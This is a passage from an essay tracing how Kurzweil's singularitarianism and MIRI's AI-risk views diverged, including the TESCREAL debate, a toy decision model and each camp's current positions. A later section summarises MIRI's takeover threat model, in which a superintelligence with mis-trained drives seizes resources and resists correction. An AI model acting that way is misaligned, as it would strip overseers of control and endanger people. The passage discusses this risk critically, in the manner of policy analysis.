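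Torres also points to a shared picture of a good future. Torres imagines a map of ideologies six feet wide, on which the seven look separate from close up but merge into one spot when seen from across the room, with Gebru and Torres more than five feet away from it. Torres compares Yudkowsky with Gil Verdon, who leads the accelerationists (people who want AI built as fast as possible). Both men want superintelligence and a civilisation that spreads across the galaxies. Torres argues that the only significant difference is that Yudkowsky wants the machine to adopt human values first, and attributes their hostility to the "narcissism of small differences". Kurzweil also wants human values to survive, so he is closer to Yudkowsky than Verdon is. If Torres is right about Verdon, the argument should apply even more strongly to the founders of SU.

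The astrophysicist Adam Becker independently reached a similar view in *More Everything Forever* (2025), which calls the shared outlook "the ideology of technological salvation". Kirkus Reviews reports that he attributes its hold on the tech industry to groupthink. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell's 2025 review of the book, names Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky as the creators of this "loosely shared vision". They hoped that humanity would use AI to turn stars into resources, or feared that a runaway AI would use humanity as a resource. Torres quotes Becker's summary of the creed: "Align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest."

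That line fairly describes what Kurzweil and Yudkowsky share and also shows where they differ. Both accept that if AI has good goals, an extraordinary future follows. Kurzweil thinks AI will probably have good goals, while Yudkowsky thinks that, as things stand, it almost certainly won't.

Suppose that an AI built now has good goals with probability p, that waiting would raise the probability to q but lose a share d of the benefits, and that a catastrophe is worth nothing. Then building now is better only if p is greater than q × (1 − d). An optimist who sets p at 0.9, q at 0.95 and d at 0.1 compares 0.9 with 0.855 and builds now. A pessimist with p at 0.05, q at 0.5 and the same d compares 0.05 with 0.45 and waits. The numbers are made up, but these two people have identical values and want governments to do opposite things. Torres's "small difference" is small when comparing hopes for the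 distant future, but very large when deciding what to do next year.

On that second map, Torres is unexpectedly close to MIRI. The writer Ozy Brennan, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, pointed out in 2024 that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's 2025 summary of the paper, reports its conclusion that nobody can build a safe general system whose uses are undefined. MIRI reaches nearly the same practical conclusion for different reasons. So on whether to build AGI now, MIRI agrees with its severest critics and disagrees with Kurzweil.

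Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts much of Torres's thesis. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree about nearly everything to do with AI, but they agree that the future will soon become very strange, that human minds are not unique and that our descendants should spread to the stars. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would also notice how much they had in common. But Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of each person in it, and writes as though anybody who accepts one of the seven ideas accepts them all. Many effective altruists, for instance, worry about AI without being transhumanists. The comparison with political parties also shows that people who share assumptions can still have important differences, since it matters which party wins even though both believe in elections.

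Torres has since denied claiming that everyone in the movement believes the same things, but the definition has changed. Torres's 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, first applies the label to people who endorse most or all of the bundle, and later to anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. The newer essay applies it only to people who believe that we ought to create a posthuman species. This is the best of the three definitions because it depends on a person's beliefs rather than their associations. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both seem to meet it.

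Readers who replied to that essay on LessWrong raised other objections. Torres admits that the word was meant to describe people whom its inventors consider racist, sexist and dangerous, so it is an accusation as well as a description. One reader complained that the essay gave no sources for the accusation. Another doubted Torres's claim that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist and guessed that 5 to 10 per cent of adults there are. Torres's claim also appears to be a guess.

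Even if Torres and Becker are right that both organisations came from one movement, a movement can still split, so common origins don't show whether the organisations later separated over doctrine. Quarrels within a movement are often the most bitter, because its members agree on enough to care about their remaining differences.

### The case that they are two traditions

Other people see two opposed traditions. Yudkowsky distinguished Kurzweil's school from Good's in 2007, though he thought their core claims compatible. Thiel thought the Institute had moved from transhumanism to Luddism. Andreessen treats the two outlooks as enemies and has called developing AI "a moral obligation".

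Thiel's version is the most useful here because it includes dates, and it implies that the opposition is real but fairly recent. Yudkowsky would dispute the word "Luddite", since he wants to stop one technology and is keen on most others. Torres would go further and say that Yudkowsky still wants that technology too, once somebody knows how to make it safe. On this point Torres is more accurate than Thiel.

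Most people who describe a sharp division between the camps wrote after 2022, when chatbots made the argument about AI urgent, and they tend to apply that division to earlier years. It would have been hard to make in 2009, when the Institute's director of research was on Singularity University's faculty.

### What Kurzweil wants now

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the two dates from his earlier book, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect people's brains to computers during the 2030s. He also expects medicine to start adding a year of life for every year that passes in the early 2030s. When he spoke in 2006, he had predicted this for 2021.

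The date of 2029 looks much less bold now than it did in 2012. Stuart Armstrong's case at the last Summit for distrusting such dates has also lost some of its support. The Singularity Institute publicised his figures in a newsletter that now carries a note that the findings rest on an error in the dataset. The error doesn't affect his argument that nobody can predict when a missing idea will be found, because that argument doesn't depend on the figures.

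Kurzweil has acknowledged the risks. The book has a chapter on perils, and in 2017 he took part in the conference at Asilomar in California that drew up principles for developing AI responsibly. He sat on a panel there with Jaan Tallinn, one of MIRI's main donors. But he opposed the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. He thought its criterion was too vague and the benefits to medicine and other fields were too great to delay, and he feared that those who paused would fall behind those who did not. In interviews about the book, he said that simply being against AI made no sense.

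On the new dates, human-level AI would arrive in 2029, and the merger that he relies on to keep it human would follow at some point in the 2030s. By his own reasoning, the years between are safe only if they are uneventful or the laboratories solve the Institute's problem by then. He seems to be counting on the laboratories, whose safety work he has praised.

### What MIRI wants now

MIRI has moved much further. It had sold its conference to turn from persuading the public to doing research, but in January 2024 it announced that policy work would come first, public communication second and research third. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understands far better how to make it safe.

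Part of the reason is how the research went. In 2016, Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of five of MIRI's best recent results, and its advisers compared the total to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if powerful AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed, and the grant-makers called their own view of the research uncertain. But the most capable systems since then have been built with deep learning, and MIRI had little to offer the people building them.

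Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in 2015, put the case for stopping in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It runs roughly like this:

1. Engineers do not write a modern AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read the goals off the numbers.
2. Training for good behaviour produces drives that match what the trainers wanted only in the conditions of training. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it fed them, and they went on to invent sweeteners with no food value.
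3. A superintelligence with such drives would take the resources that people need, and it would win.
4. There is no second attempt, because the first failure kills everyone.

They want a treaty that stops the work everywhere and requires supervision of advanced chips held in numbers above a threshold, which could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. In late 2025 MIRI's governance researchers also published a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead.

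The second step is the most open to dispute. Companies constantly retrain their models and have mostly kept them useful so far. If progress is gradual, they may keep catching their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that corrections that work on a weak system may fail on one strong enough to resist them, and no experiment on weak systems can rule this out. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't justify the certainty in their title. Karnofsky's 2012 complaint that disaster requires many claims to all be true still applies to some extent.

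### Whether this distance existed in 2012

Almost all the change in views since 2012 has been MIRI's. Before the sale, Kurzweil already held to his predicted dates, expected humans to merge with machines, and disliked the idea of halting technology. In its tax return for 2013, MIRI still allowed for building a superintelligence "as necessary", but by 2024 it wanted nobody to build one.

Farrell writes that Yudkowsky and his circle began as optimists and grew more pessimistic. This is true, but it combines two changes that happened many years apart. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky stopped expecting a superintelligence to be good on its own, which separated him from Kurzweil's expectations. By April 2022 he had also stopped believing that anyone would learn in time how to make one good, and this set him against what Kurzweil wanted people to do. The Institute sold the Summit about ten years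 after the first change and perhaps ten years before the second. At the time it still hoped to succeed and regarded a hopeful audience as a source of recruits.

The gap had probably begun to widen by 2016, when Open Philanthropy found that MIRI assigned an "unusually high probability" to catastrophic accidents compared with other people working on AI safety. But MIRI was still asking for money to hire researchers, not for a ban.

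Events also pushed Yudkowsky and Kurzweil apart. Since about 2003 Yudkowsky had held that he should not build a powerful AI until he knew how to make it safe. In 2012 hardly anyone else was close to building one, so the rule mostly restrained the Institute, and Kurzweil could ignore it. Once large companies were building such systems, applying the rule meant telling them to stop, which Kurzweil could not accept.
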